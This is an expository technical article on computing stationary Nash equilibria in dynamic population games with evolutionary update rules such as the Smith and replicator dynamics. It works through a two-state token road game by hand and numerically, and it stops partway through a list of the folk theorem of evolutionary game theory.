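# Computing stationary Nash equilibria in large population games with replicator dynamics and related evolutionary rules

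## Large population games and the equilibrium to be computed

A population game models many agents who each choose an action, where the payoff to an action depends on how many agents choose it and how many choose its alternatives. The textbook example is commuters choosing a route to work. In a dynamic population game, each agent also has a personal state that changes over time, partly in response to its own choices. Examples are the charge in a car battery, an infection status, and a balance of tokens. The usual prediction for such a game is a stationary Nash equilibrium, which consists of a way of behaving that no agent can improve on and a distribution of agents over personal states that stays constant under this behaviour.

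Very small games can be solved by hand. For larger ones, a common method is to start from arbitrary behaviour and simulate an evolutionary dynamic, a rule that gradually shifts behaviour from actions that pay less towards actions that pay more. The best known of these rules is the replicator dynamic, which has roots in biology. If the simulation settles, the point it reaches is a candidate for the equilibrium. Genetic algorithms are also called "evolutionary", but they are a different method that recombines and mutates whole candidate solutions and keeps the fittest. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Computing Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (Rezaee, 2026) applies them to games with two or three players.

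### Games without personal states

*Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2009) lists five traits of a population game. There are many agents, and each has little or no effect on the others' payoffs. The agents belong to a finite number of populations, whose members share the same actions and payoffs. Agents are anonymous, so payoffs depend on how many others take each action, not on who they are. Payoffs also change continuously as the mix of actions in the population changes.

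The mathematics is simplest with a continuum of agents, where a single agent has zero weight. Sandholm defends the continuum as a fair model of real, finite populations when one agent's effect on the others is small, or when agents ignore that effect in deciding what to do. For example, a trip on a road might be worth 1 − 4m, where m is the share of the population using the road. With 1,000 agents, one extra driver raises m by 0.001 and lowers the value of everybody's trip by 0.004, so an agent who ignores this effect makes a very small mistake.

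For a single population with n actions, write xᵢ for the share of agents taking action i and Fᵢ(x) for the payoff to action i when the shares are x. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, then defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of shares x such that

xᵢ > 0 implies Fᵢ(x) ≥ Fⱼ(x) for every action j.

Every action that anybody takes must be a best action. Actions that nobody takes may pay less, or just as much, but never more.

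Suppose agents can either use the road above or stay at home for a payoff of 0. If fewer than a quarter of them drive, driving has a payoff above 0, so those at home would gain by driving. If more than a quarter drive, the drivers would gain by staying at home. The only share of drivers at which nobody gains by switching is m = 0.25, where both actions have a payoff of 0.

Some games have several equilibria. One of Sandholm's examples is a coordination game with two actions, whose payoffs are x₁ and 2x₂, so each action's payoff rises with the share of agents who take it. In its three equilibria, all agents take the first action, all take the second, or two thirds take the first and one third take the second. A method that computes an equilibrium of such a game finds only one of them, and which one may depend on its starting point.

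### Adding personal states

Commuters with a fixed set of routes face the same choice every morning, but what an agent with a battery or a token balance does today changes what it can do tomorrow. *Dynamic Population Games* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2021) sets out a finite, discrete-time model for this case. The model allows several types of agent, with different discount factors for instance, but one type is enough to show how it works.

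Each agent is in one of finitely many states, and the state distribution d gives the share of the population in each state. In each period, an agent picks an action according to the policy π, where π(a | x) is the probability that an agent in state x takes action a. The pair (d, π) is called the social state.

- The transition probabilities p(x⁺ | x, a) give the chance that an agent in state x who takes action a will be in state x⁺ in the next period.
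- The immediate payoff r(x, a) is what the agent gets in the current period.
- The discount factor α, at least 0 and below 1, is the weight of a payoff one period ahead relative to the same payoff now.

Both p and r may depend on the social state, and agents affect one another only through this dependence. In an epidemic, a healthy agent's probability of becoming infected rises with the share of infected agents and falls if agents keep their distance. In a congested power grid, how fast an electric car charges depends on how many other cars are charging.

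Now fix the social state and look at one agent. It faces what operations researchers call a Markov decision process: a decision problem for a single decision-maker whose current state and action determine the odds of the next state. Four quantities describe the agent's prospects. The first two average over the actions that the policy prescribes:

R(x) = Σₐ π(a | x) r(x, a)

P(x⁺ | x) = Σₐ π(a | x) p(x⁺ | x, a)

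R(x) is the expected payoff this period in state x. P is a matrix with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and each row sums to 1.

The value V(x) is the expected sum of all present and future payoffs, suitably discounted, for an agent that starts in x and follows π for ever. It satisfies a recursion, because the value today is today's payoff plus α times the expected value tomorrow. In vector form the recursion is V = R + αPV. Moving the last term to the left gives a set of linear equations with the solution

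V = (I − αP)⁻¹ R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists when α is below 1. It equals the infinite sum I + αP + α²P² + …, and the term αᵏPᵏR is the discounted payoff that the agent expects k periods from now.

The action value Q(x, a) belongs to an agent that takes action a now, whatever the policy prescribes, and follows π from the next period on:

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + α Σ p(x⁺ | x, a) V(x⁺), with the sum running over all next states x⁺.

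Agents in a dynamic game compare actions by Q, as agents in a static game compare them by the payoff F. An agent that considered only immediate payoff would spend every token at once. Q also includes the payoff that a saved token could bring later.

### The two conditions

A social state (d, π) is a stationary Nash equilibrium if it meets two conditions in every state x.

1. Stationarity: d(x) = Σ d(x⁻) P(x | x⁻), with the sum running over all previous states x⁻. After one period of everybody following π, the share of agents in each state is what it was before.
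2. Optimality: π(a | x) > 0 implies Q(x, a) ≥ Q(x, b) for every action b available in x. Agents take only actions with the highest action value.

Stationarity means that the shares stay constant, even though individual agents keep moving between states. Finding a stationary distribution is routine linear algebra when the matrix P is fixed, but here P may depend on the unknowns d and π. Optimality must hold in every state, including empty ones, because an agent deciding whether to enter an empty state needs to know what it would sensibly do there.

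The two conditions treat the population differently. When a single agent considers changing its policy, it takes the state distribution as given, since it is too small to change it. But this distribution must be the one that results when all agents follow the equilibrium policy. *Chemotactic aggregation as cue-mediated adaptation toward Nash equilibrium* (2026), which applies stationary games of this kind to spatial patterning in biology, likewise separates the two requirements into individual optimality and consistency.

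### Why one-step deviations are enough

Optimality as stated above rules out only deviations in which an agent takes action a once and then returns to the policy. Longer deviations, such as saving tokens for several periods and then spending them in a run, do not need to be checked separately.

If no one-step deviation from π raises the payoff, then neither does any plan that departs from π during the next k periods and then returns to it. From the last period in which it departs, such a plan is a one-step deviation, so replacing that departure with π's choice cannot lower the payoff. Repeating this at most k times turns the plan into π without ever lowering its payoff. A plan that never returns to π cannot do better than π either. If immediate payoffs lie between −M and M, making the plan follow π after period k changes its total payoff by at most 2Mαᵏ/(1 − α), which tends to zero as k grows.

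Elokda and colleagues reach the same result through policy iteration, a standard algorithm that computes the value of a policy, switches to the actions with the highest Q, and repeats. If the algorithm starts at an equilibrium policy, it stops immediately because no action has a higher Q than the ones the policy already uses. Any policy at which the algorithm stops is optimal.

With 20 states and 5 actions in each, there are 100 action values to compute, compared with about 9.5 × 10¹³ deterministic policies to which an agent could deviate.

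Q is a forecast that assumes the social state stays constant. This is false away from equilibrium, where the state distribution changes, and payoffs and transition probabilities change with it. Elokda and colleagues accept this, arguing that agents who find the population's future too hard to predict may reasonably use its present state instead. That is debatable as a description of how real people adjust, but it does no harm when computing an equilibrium, since Q has to be right only at the point where the search ends.

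### From anonymous sequential games to dynamic population games

Economists have long modelled competition over time as a stochastic game, a framework that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The standard solution has been the Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy depends on the current states of all players. *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub, 2010) argues that in large populations it is hard to believe that anyone keeps track of every competitor, and that computing the equilibrium becomes infeasible. Even if a player only counts how many of 1,000 others are in each of 10 states, there are about 3 × 10²¹ possible combinations of counts, and the strategy has to cover every one.

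Jovanovic and Rosenthal's *Anonymous Sequential Games* (1986; journal version 1988) replaced the many players with a continuum. Each player's payoff and next state depend on its own state and action and on the joint distribution of the other players' states and actions. Individual shocks average out over the continuum, so this distribution changes predictably. Jovanovic and Rosenthal proved that an equilibrium exists when all shocks are individual, and Bergin and Bernhardt (1989) extended the proof to games that also have shocks common to all players. Hugo Hopenhayn, studying how industries evolve, used the version in which the distribution stays constant, and in 1992 named it stationary equilibrium.

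Engineers and mathematicians developed similar models in the 2000s. Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines published theirs in 2006, and Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions followed in 2007 with the name now used, mean field games. These games usually run in continuous time, and solving one means solving two linked equations. The equation for optimal behaviour runs backwards from a condition at the final time, and the equation for the distribution runs forwards from a condition at the start. Gomes, Mohr and Souza (2012), in *Continuous time finite state mean field games*, kept this structure but reduced the agents' states to a finite set. Neumann (2019), in *Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games with Finite State and Action Space*, also made the actions finite and looked for equilibria in which both the strategy and the distribution are constant, which removes time from the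 problem.

Dynamic population games are the discrete-time counterpart. Elokda and colleagues say the class was not new, but they linked it to the older theory by showing that every dynamic population game has a static population game with the same equilibria, so the evolutionary rules for static games can be applied to it. Work in continuous time has also continued, for instance in *Evolutionary Analysis of Continuous-time Finite-state Mean Field Games with Discounted Payoffs* by Pedroso, Agazzi and colleagues (2025).

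Existing results mostly support using an equilibrium of the infinite game to approximate play in a large finite population. *A Link between Sequential Semi-anonymous Nonatomic Games and their Large Finite Counterparts* (2015) proves that players in a large finite game who adopt the equilibrium rules of the continuum game come close to equilibrium payoffs on average, and closer as their number grows. In simulations in Grassi's bachelor's thesis, *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026), the distance between the finite and infinite models fell in proportion to 1/√N for N agents. Adlakha and colleagues describe how the approximation can fail when states can grow without limit and large states bring increasing returns, because a few dominant firms may emerge whose actions their rivals cannot sensibly ignore. Dynamic population games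 exclude unlimited growth of this kind because they allow only a finite set of states.

### The token game

A game with two states can be solved completely by hand, so it makes a good test for any algorithm. The example here is the earlier road with an entry fee in tokens. An agent holds either one token or none, and these are the two states.

| State | Action | Payoff now | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
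| Token | Use the road | 1 − 4m | No token |
| Token | Wait | 0 | Token |
| No token | No choice | 0 | Token with probability 0.5, otherwise no token |

The discount factor is 0.9. Let d be the share of the population holding a token and π the probability that a holder uses the road. These two numbers describe the social state, and the share on the road is m = dπ.

Start with stationarity. Each period a share dπ of the population spends its token, and a share 0.5(1 − d) receives one. The number of holders stays constant when the two are equal, which gives

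d = 1/(1 + 2π) and therefore m = π/(1 + 2π).

For optimality, write V₁ for the value of holding a token and V₀ for the value of holding none. An agent without a token gets nothing now and has an even chance of a token next period, so V₀ = 0.9(0.5V₁ + 0.5V₀), or V₀ = (9/11)V₁. The action values for a holder are

Q(use) = 1 − 4m + 0.9V₀ and Q(wait) = 0.9V₁.

A holder follows the policy, so V₁ = π Q(use) + (1 − π) Q(wait). Solving for V₁ gives V₁ = 55π(1 − 4m)/(5.5 + 9π), and putting this back into the action values gives

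Q(use) − Q(wait) = (1 − 4m) × 5.5/(5.5 + 9π).

The fraction on the right is always positive, so using the road is better than waiting exactly when a trip is worth more than 0, that is, when m is below 0.25. With the social state constant, a trip next period is worth the same as a trip now, so an impatient agent has no reason to delay a trip with positive value.

If m were below 0.25, every holder would have to use the road, so π = 1, but stationarity would then give m = 1/3, which is not below 0.25. If m were above 0.25, every holder would have to wait, so π = 0 and m = 0, which is also a contradiction. Therefore m = 0.25, and stationarity requires π/(1 + 2π) = 0.25, whose only solution is π = 0.5. This gives d = 0.5. In the only equilibrium, half the population holds tokens and half of the holders use the road.

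To see the same thing in numbers, take four policies, each with the state distribution that it keeps constant:

| π | d | m | Value of a trip | Q(use) | Q(wait) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.769 | 0.532 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.333 | −1.264 | −1.138 |

In the first two rows holders would gain by using the road more, and in the last by using it less.

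Optimality alone would not have determined the answer. Suppose that 90 per cent of agents hold tokens and 5 in 18 holders use the road. Then m is again 0.25, every action is worth 0, and no agent can gain by acting differently. But a quarter of the population spends a token and only 5 per cent receive one, so the share of holders falls from 0.9 to 0.7 by the next period.

The equilibrium is a poor outcome for the agents, who all end up with a payoff of 0. If only one holder in six used the road, 75 per cent of the population would hold tokens, an eighth would drive, and each trip would be worth 0.5. But no agent has a reason to hold back, and the tokens do not enforce it. They cap long-run use of the road at a third of the population, which is above the quarter that would drive anyway. Handing out tokens more slowly would make the cap bind.

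In the first row of the table, nobody uses the road. Everybody holds a token and nobody spends one, so the state distribution does not change and stationarity holds. Everybody also receives exactly 0, as in the true equilibrium, so the payoffs received would not distinguish the two. The row fails to be an equilibrium because staying off the road is not optimal. A single agent who drove once would find the road empty and gain 1, and no other agent would notice. An agent who drove every time it held a token would gain more, with a value satisfying V₁ = 1 + 0.9 × (9/11)V₁, or about 3.79. The one-step check exposes the false equilibrium but understates how much an agent could gain by deviating repeatedly.

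## Setting up the iteration: one update for behaviour, one for the state distribution

Algebra was enough to solve the token game, but larger games need an iteration. The best policy depends on the state distribution, and the distribution that stays constant depends on the policy. The usual approach is to guess both and then adjust them in small steps. The state distribution changes according to how agents move between states under the current policy, and the policy shifts towards actions with higher action values.

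A theorem by Elokda and colleagues connects this procedure to the theory of static games. They proved that every dynamic population game has a static population game with the same equilibria, publishing the result in 2021 and restating it in a shorter letter in 2024.

### A static game with the same equilibria

The state distribution one period after d is dP, so d is stationary when d = dP. The net flow is w = dP − d, where w(x) is the share of the population that enters state x in one period minus the share that leaves it.

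The static game has two sorts of population:

- Each state x has a behaviour population of mass 1. Its actions are those available in x, its shares are the probabilities π(a | x), and its payoffs are the action values Q(x, a).
- There is also one "nature" population of mass 1. Its actions are the states themselves, its shares are the state distribution d, and its payoff to state x is the net flow w(x).

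If the dynamic game has several types of agent, each pair of type and state has its own behaviour population. Each type also has its own nature population, with a mass equal to that type's share of all agents.

The nature population is a bookkeeping device and contains no decision-makers. It turns the stationarity condition into a Nash condition, so that one theory covers both. Each behaviour population has mass 1 regardless of how many agents are in the corresponding state, so the static game enforces optimal behaviour even in empty states.

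For the token game, the construction gives a behaviour population for token holders, who choose between "use" and "wait", and a trivial one for agents without a token, who have no choice. In the nature population, the payoff to "token" is 0.5(1 − d) − dπ, and the payoff to "no token" is its negative. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of agents held tokens and 5 in 18 holders drove. That state passed the optimality test but was not stationary. Here it is not a Nash equilibrium, because "token" has a payoff of −0.2 and "no token" has 0.2, yet nine tenths of the nature population plays "token".

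### Why the equilibria coincide

With Q as the payoff, the Nash condition for the behaviour populations is the optimality condition of the dynamic game, so it needs no further argument. We still need to show that the nature population is in equilibrium exactly when d = dP.

If d = dP, every net flow is 0. All states then have the same payoff, so any distribution over them, including d, satisfies the Nash condition.

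For the other direction, suppose the nature population is in Nash equilibrium, so that every occupied state has the highest net flow. The net flows sum to 0 because the entries of dP and of d both sum to 1. If some net flow were not 0, the highest would be positive, and every occupied state would be gaining agents. Empty states cannot lose agents, so the net flows would have a positive sum, which is a contradiction. The net flows are therefore all 0, and d = dP.

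The 2021 proof is shorter. In a Nash equilibrium, no distribution over the states has a higher average payoff than d. But dP is also a distribution, and its average payoff exceeds that of d by the sum of the squares of the net flows. This excess cannot be positive, so each net flow must be 0.

The sign of the payoffs matters. In the token game with d = 1 and π = 1, everybody holds a token and is about to spend it. If the payoff to a state were its net loss of agents instead of its net gain, "token" would have a payoff of 1 and "no token" a payoff of −1. The nature population would then be in equilibrium even though every agent is about to change state.

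### Existence

Every population game with continuous payoffs has at least one Nash equilibrium. This standard result applies if Q and w are continuous in (d, π). The model assumes that p and r are continuous, and P and R are sums of products of these with the policy, so they are continuous too. When α is below 1, the inverse of I − αP exists for every P, so it also varies continuously. V, Q and w are therefore continuous, and every dynamic population game has a stationary Nash equilibrium.

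Elokda and colleagues also prove existence directly. They map each social state (d, π) to the distribution dP together with the set of all policies that use only actions with the highest Q. A social state that belongs to its own image is a stationary Nash equilibrium. Kakutani's fixed point theorem guarantees that one exists if the set of best policies is never empty and contains every mixture of its members, and if the limit of best policies for a converging sequence of social states is a best policy for the limiting state. The last condition relies on continuity.

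Without it, a stationary Nash equilibrium may not exist. Suppose we change the token game so that a trip is worth 1 when fewer than a quarter of the population drive and −1 otherwise. If the share on the road is below a quarter, every holder should drive, but then stationarity puts a third of the population on the road. If the share is a quarter or more, no holder should drive, but then the road is empty.

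The existence of a stationary equilibrium also does not mean that agents will reach it. Suppose a game has two states and every agent switches state in every period, regardless of their actions. The only stationary distribution has half the agents in each state. If 80 per cent of the population starts in one state, the share in that state alternates between 80 and 20 per cent for ever. Elokda and colleagues use periodic games like this one to make the point. The iteration avoids the problem by moving only a fraction of the agents at each step.

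### Two coupled equations

Suppose that agents act at random moments instead of all together, each of them once per unit of time on average. In a short interval of length h, a share h of the agents in each state acts. These agents leave their states, and the matrix P determines where they arrive (some arrive back where they started). The state distribution therefore changes by h(dP − d). In the two-state example, with h = 0.1, the share of 80 per cent falls to 74 and then to 69.2, and it approaches 50 without oscillating. Letting h shrink to zero turns this into a differential equation, and a second equation describes the policy:

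ḋ = dP − d

π̇(· | x) = η H(Q(x, ·), π(· | x)) for every state x

The dot stands for the rate of change over time. The update rule H takes the action values and current action probabilities in a state and returns a change in those probabilities. The number η sets how fast behaviour adjusts relative to movement between states. Elokda and colleagues generally expect people to revise their policy no more often than they act, so that η is at most 1. For computing an equilibrium, they treat both η and H as settings to tune.

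In the static game, the equation for d is also an update rule that moves the nature population in the direction of its own payoffs. This is the projection dynamic, but here the projection changes nothing, because the net flows sum to 0 and never make the mass in an empty state negative.

The system is at rest when both right-hand sides are 0. The first is 0 exactly when the distribution is stationary. The second is 0 exactly when the policy is optimal, provided that H has Nash stationarity, meaning that it stops changing the policy only when every action in use is optimal. The Smith and projection rules have this property, but the replicator rule does not. With a suitable H, the rest points are therefore the stationary Nash equilibria. This follows from the two equations alone, but the reduction to a static game helps with the harder question of whether the system ever comes to rest, because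 it allows the use of convergence theorems for static games.

### The loop

A computer replaces the differential equations by many short steps. For one type of agent, the loop is:

```
choose starting values for d and π, a time step h and a rate η
repeat
    evaluate p and r at the current (d, π)
    P(x⁺|x) = Σₐ π(a|x) p(x⁺|x,a)
    R(x)    = Σₐ π(a|x) r(x,a)
    solve (I − αP) V = R for V
    Q(x,a)  = r(x,a) + α Σ p(x⁺|x,a) V(x⁺)
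    w       = dP − d
    u(·|x)  = H(Q(x,·), π(·|x)) for every state x
    d       = d + h w
    π       = π + h η u
until all entries of w and u are close to 0
```

Each step computes both changes, w and u, from the old social state before updating d and π. The new d is a proper distribution when h is at most 1, since it equals (1 − h)d + h dP, a weighted average of two distributions. Some rules don't guarantee a valid policy under this condition, so hη has to be small enough to keep all the policy's probabilities between 0 and 1.

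With several types, the program repeats the lines from P to u for each type. The types influence one another only through p and r.

### One step of the token game

In this example, 80 per cent of agents initially hold a token and a fifth of the holders drive, so d = 0.8 and π = 0.2. The example uses a time step of 0.1, η = 1 and the Smith rule. With two actions, this rule raises the share of agents using the better action at a rate equal to the share not yet using it times its payoff advantage.

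The share on the road is m = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and a trip is worth 1 − 4 × 0.16 = 0.36. A holder drives with probability 0.2, so R is 0.072 with a token and 0 without. The two value equations are

V₁ = 0.072 + 0.9(0.8V₁ + 0.2V₀)

V₀ = 0.9(0.5V₁ + 0.5V₀)

and their solution is V₁ ≈ 0.542 and V₀ ≈ 0.444. From these come the action values of a holder:

Q(use) = 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.444 ≈ 0.759

Q(wait) = 0.9 × 0.542 ≈ 0.488

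Driving has a higher payoff, by about 0.271, and 80 per cent of holders are not yet driving, so the Smith rule gives a change of 0.8 × 0.271 ≈ 0.217. Adding a tenth of this raises π to about 0.222. In a full period, 16 per cent of the population would spend a token and 10 per cent would receive one, so the net flow into the token state is −0.06. Adding a tenth of this lowers d to 0.794.

The next step starts from the new pair. The road is slightly busier, so the value of a trip falls to 0.296 and the advantage of driving falls to 0.217. The step gives d ≈ 0.787 and π ≈ 0.239. The policy changes more slowly than before because the advantage of driving is shrinking, while the stock of tokens falls faster because more holders spend them. Both variables are moving toward the equilibrium value of 0.5, d from above and π from below.

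### Why not jump straight to the best response

It is tempting to skip the small steps. Plain fixed-point iteration replaces π with the best policy against the current social state, replaces d with dP, and repeats. From the same starting point, the token game then goes as follows:

| Round | d | π | Share on the road | Value of a trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.74 | −1.96 |
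| 2 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.565 | 1 | 0.565 | −1.26 |
| 4 | 0.218 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rounds end up alternating forever between d = 0.6, with every token holder driving, and d = 0.2, with nobody driving. Computing the full stationary distribution after each policy change does not help. The iteration then alternates between a state where a third of agents hold tokens and every holder drives, and one where every agent holds a token and nobody drives.

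In equilibrium, half of the holders drive, and none gains by switching because both actions have the same payoff. When the payoffs differ, the best response is for all holders to drive or for none to, so an iteration that jumps to the best response skips over the equilibrium each time, while one that takes small steps can stop between these extremes.

### The forward-backward problem

Solving a general mean field game means finding how behaviour and the distribution evolve from a given starting distribution when agents foresee everything that follows. The backward equation for values depends on the whole future path of the distribution, and the forward equation for the distribution depends on all earlier behaviour, so the two must be solved together. With 20 states and 100 periods, there are 2,000 unknown values and 2,000 unknown population shares.

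The loop above runs only forwards, from any starting point the user chooses. Elokda and colleagues consider this the main computational advantage of their formulation. However, the loop yields only an endpoint, whereas the forward-backward system yields an equilibrium path from the given start. For finite-state games, *Continuous time finite state mean field games* links the two with a theorem that solutions of the forward-backward system converge to stationary ones in an appropriate limit.

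The token game is simple enough that we can find an equilibrium path by hand. Suppose that 80 per cent of agents again start with tokens and that exactly a quarter of the population drives in every period. Each trip is then worth 0 now and in the future, so no agent can gain by driving more or less. The share of agents holding tokens falls from 0.8 to 0.65, then to 0.575, and approaches 0.5. The share of holders who drive rises from 0.31 to 0.38, then to 0.43, and also approaches 0.5. This is the endpoint that the loop is meant to find, but in the loop the share of the population that drives starts at 16 per cent and rises gradually, rather than being a quarter from the first period.

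### Values for a population that stands still

A token is worth 0 along this equilibrium path, but the first step of the loop valued it at 0.542. That value was calculated as if the road would always stay as quiet as it is now and the agent would keep driving only one time in five when it holds a token. An agent that expected the road to stay this quiet but planned its own behaviour optimally would drive at every chance and value the token at 1.366.

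The loop uses the cruder figure because it takes little computation. Solving a single set of linear equations gives all the values. These values have to be right only at a stationary Nash equilibrium, where the cruder figure has no error and all three ways of valuing a token give 0.

Errors elsewhere affect the path the iteration takes and could keep it from settling. They also matter a great deal when researchers use that path to forecast behaviour. Elokda and colleagues describe epidemic models that use the two equations in this way, for instance to predict the peak number of infections. Early in an outbreak, agents who expect today's low infection rate to last will take less care than agents who see the wave coming. The 2021 version of the work leaves it to future research to test which kind of agent real people resemble more.

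Agents could instead value their options at the long-run distribution, as in an earlier model of industry competition by Gabriel Weintraub, Lanier Benkard and Benjamin Van Roy. Elokda and colleagues object that this suits epidemics badly. If recovery brings immunity, the disease eventually dies out, so agents who looked only at the long run would ignore the outbreak around them.

### Neumann's myopic adjustment process

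Neumann (2020), in *A Myopic Adjustment Process for Mean Field Games*, also assumes that agents treat the current population distribution as permanent, in continuous-time games with finitely many states and actions. Agents choose a strategy that is optimal against that distribution, planning all their future actions and not only the next one. Neumann makes this assumption partly because there is in general no way to compute an agent's best strategy when the distribution changes.

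In this process, behaviour switches immediately to a best response, as if η were infinite, so there is no equation for π. Only the state distribution changes gradually. When several strategies are equally good, the population may mix them in any proportion, so the process specifies a set of permitted directions for the distribution instead of just one. The stationary equilibria are exactly the points where the distribution can remain constant.

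Neumann illustrates the process with customers of two mobile phone providers, each of which is more attractive the more customers it has. Switching is costly and takes effect with a delay, and a few customers change provider at random. Suppose the providers are equally good, the switching cost is 1 per unit of time, the discount rate is 0.1, and deliberate moves occur at rate 1 and random moves at rate 0.1. The paper's formulas then imply that customers of provider 1 want to leave if its share is below 0.417, customers of provider 2 want to leave if provider 1's share is above 0.583, and nobody wants to leave in between. The process has three resting points to which it returns after a small disturbance, at shares of about 0.09, 0.5 and 0.91 for provider 1.

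Two more equilibria lie exactly at the thresholds, where customers of one provider are indifferent and some of them switch. The process moves away from both. Just below 0.417 the share falls towards 0.09, and just above it the share rises towards 0.5. This is why Neumann's general results on local convergence cover only equilibria with a single optimal strategy, which assigns one action to each state. If the transition rates under that strategy also do not depend on the distribution, and every state can be reached from every other, the process converges to the equilibrium exponentially fast from nearby. Neumann also has a theorem on convergence from any starting point, for games with only two strategies worth considering. Under its conditions, the process either converges to an equilibrium with a single optimal strategy or ends up moving among distributions at which both strategies are optimal.

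These results do not cover the token game. Its equilibrium requires holders to split evenly between two actions, and its payoffs depend on agents' actions, whereas payoffs and transitions in Neumann's model depend only on which states agents are in. Using a separate equation that changes the policy gradually allows for both features.

### Populations of fixed plans

Evolutionary game theorists had arrived at games with personal states in a different way. Eitan Altman and Yezekael Hayel introduced the class in *Markov Decision Evolutionary Games* (2010). Agents meet in random pairs many times over a finite lifetime, and an agent's action affects both the payoff of the meeting and the agent's next state. In *Mean Field Asymptotics of Markov Decision Evolutionary Games and Teams* (2011), Tembine, Le Boudec and colleagues let the states and actions of everyone in a meeting jointly determine the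 payoffs and state transitions.

In these games, the share of the population that follows each plan evolves, where a plan fixes one action for every state. Altman, Hayel and colleagues (2009) showed how to turn such a game into an ordinary evolutionary game, using how often an agent is in each state and takes each action there. They applied the method to energy use in wireless networks.

Brunetti, Hayel and Altman (2016), in *State-Policy Dynamics in Evolutionary Games*, coupled a replicator rule for the shares of the plans to the movement of agents between states. They fully solved a case with two states. In state 1, an agent can take action x or y, and x makes it drop into state 0 sooner. In state 0, it can only take y until it recovers. They assumed that states change much faster than plans, so the state distribution is always in balance with the current mix of plans. At the rest point,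 the share of the population taking action x at any moment is the same as in the equilibrium of the game without states. The token game behaves the same way, since a quarter of the population drives whether or not the game has tokens.

That result needs some care because Brunetti and colleagues give followers of both plans the same chance of being in state 1, although those who choose x leave it sooner. The comparison therefore omits the main disadvantage of x, the time spent recovering. Their definition of equilibrium also does not require the state distribution to be stationary. In the loop for dynamic population games, the action value Q includes the future loss from a worse state, and stationarity is one of the two conditions for equilibrium.

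Elokda and colleagues object to evolving complete plans for two reasons. First, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of states, whereas a policy has only one probability per state and action. Second, when agents discount the future, a plan has no single payoff because its value depends on the agent's starting state.

Pedroso and colleagues accept the larger size and deal with the second problem by letting agents compare plans from their current state. They also object to a policy shared by the whole population, because nothing in reality forces everyone to randomise in the same way and it is hard to say what happens when one individual revises a shared policy. Elokda and colleagues concede this, and say that their policy equation describes a change across the whole population. Pedroso and colleagues instead propose a mixed stationary Nash equilibrium, in which each agent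 follows a fixed plan, different agents may follow different plans, and nobody can gain by changing plan in any state they visit.

Their version requires more of the update rule. With discounted payoffs, they prove that rest points and equilibria coincide for rules that compare plans in pairs, such as Smith's. Rules that compare each plan with the average payoff can stop at a point that is not an equilibrium, because revisions by agents in different states may offset one another. The loop avoids this problem because it adjusts the policy separately in each state.

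The two kinds of equilibrium can have the same proportion of agents taking each action in each state. Suppose that three quarters of the population in the token game drive whenever they hold a token and the remaining quarter never drive. At any time, a third of the drivers and all of the non-drivers hold a token. Half of the population then holds tokens, half of the holders drive, and a quarter of the population is on the road, just as in the equilibrium with a shared policy. If payoffs and transitions depend only on how many agents take each action in each state, averaging the behaviour in a mixed equilibrium gives a stationary Nash equilibrium, provided that any empty states are assigned an optimal action. A computed policy of 0.5 could therefore describe either holders who each drive with probability 0.5 or a population of regular drivers and people who never drive.

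## Using replicator dynamics, and why it can stop at the wrong place

The replicator dynamic is one choice for the update rule H. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced it in 1978 as a model of natural selection, in which types that reproduce faster than average take up a growing share of the population. In the social sciences, the same equation describes people copying others who are doing better.

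### From imitation to an equation

Suppose an agent in state x occasionally looks at another agent in the same state, picked at random. If the other agent's action has a higher action value, the first agent copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. Otherwise, it keeps its current action. Sandholm calls this pairwise proportional imitation.

Take two actions a and b, and write π(a) and Q(a) for π(a | x) and Q(x, a). A share π(b) of the agents use b, and each of them meets a user of a with probability π(a). If a is better, agents switch from b to a at the rate π(a)π(b)[Q(a) − Q(b)]. If a is worse, they switch the other way, and the same expression, now negative, gives the loss to a. Adding up over all actions b, and multiplying by the revision rate η, gives

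π̇(a) = η π(a) Σ π(b)[Q(a) − Q(b)] = η π(a)[Q(a) − Σ π(b)Q(b)].

The last sum is the average action value in state x, which is V(x). The replicator rule for a policy is therefore

π̇(a | x) = η π(a | x)[Q(x, a) − V(x)].

The percentage growth rate of an action is its lead over the average. With two actions, the rule reduces to π̇ = η π(1 − π)[Q(use) − Q(wait)] in the token game. At the earlier starting point of d = 0.8 and π = 0.2, driving leads by 0.271, so π grows at a rate of 0.043, compared with 0.217 under the Smith rule. The replicator rate is lower because of the extra factor π. Only one holder in five drives, so a holder looking for someone to copy seldom finds a driver. *Choice Paralysis in Evolutionary Games* (2025) defines the replicator in the same way for infinitely many strategies, with agents drawing the strategies they consider from those already in the population.

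Other kinds of imitation lead to the same equation. Sandholm shows that this happens even if agents who are dissatisfied with their own payoff copy a random other agent without checking whether that agent earns more. The population follows the replicator equation as long as the probability of copying falls linearly with the agent's own payoff.

Imitation describes real people's behavior less well in dynamic games than in static ones. An agent can see what others do, but Q is a forecast that nobody observes, and an agent entering an empty state has nobody to copy. Neither problem matters for computation, because the program calculates Q and stores a policy for every state.

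### What the rule does well

The loop already computes Q and V, so the rule adds only one subtraction and one multiplication per action. The rule is also smooth. In each state, the changes in probability sum to zero, and the rate at which an action's probability changes shrinks to zero with that probability, so the exact solution always stays a valid policy. A simple time step multiplies π(a | x) by 1 + hη[Q(x, a) − V(x)], which keeps the policy valid as long as this factor is not negative for any action. If immediate payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and α is 0.9, Q and V differ by at most 20, so any hη up to 0.05 works.

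The rule also has a well-understood relationship to Nash equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, summarise it in four statements, known as the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory:

1. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
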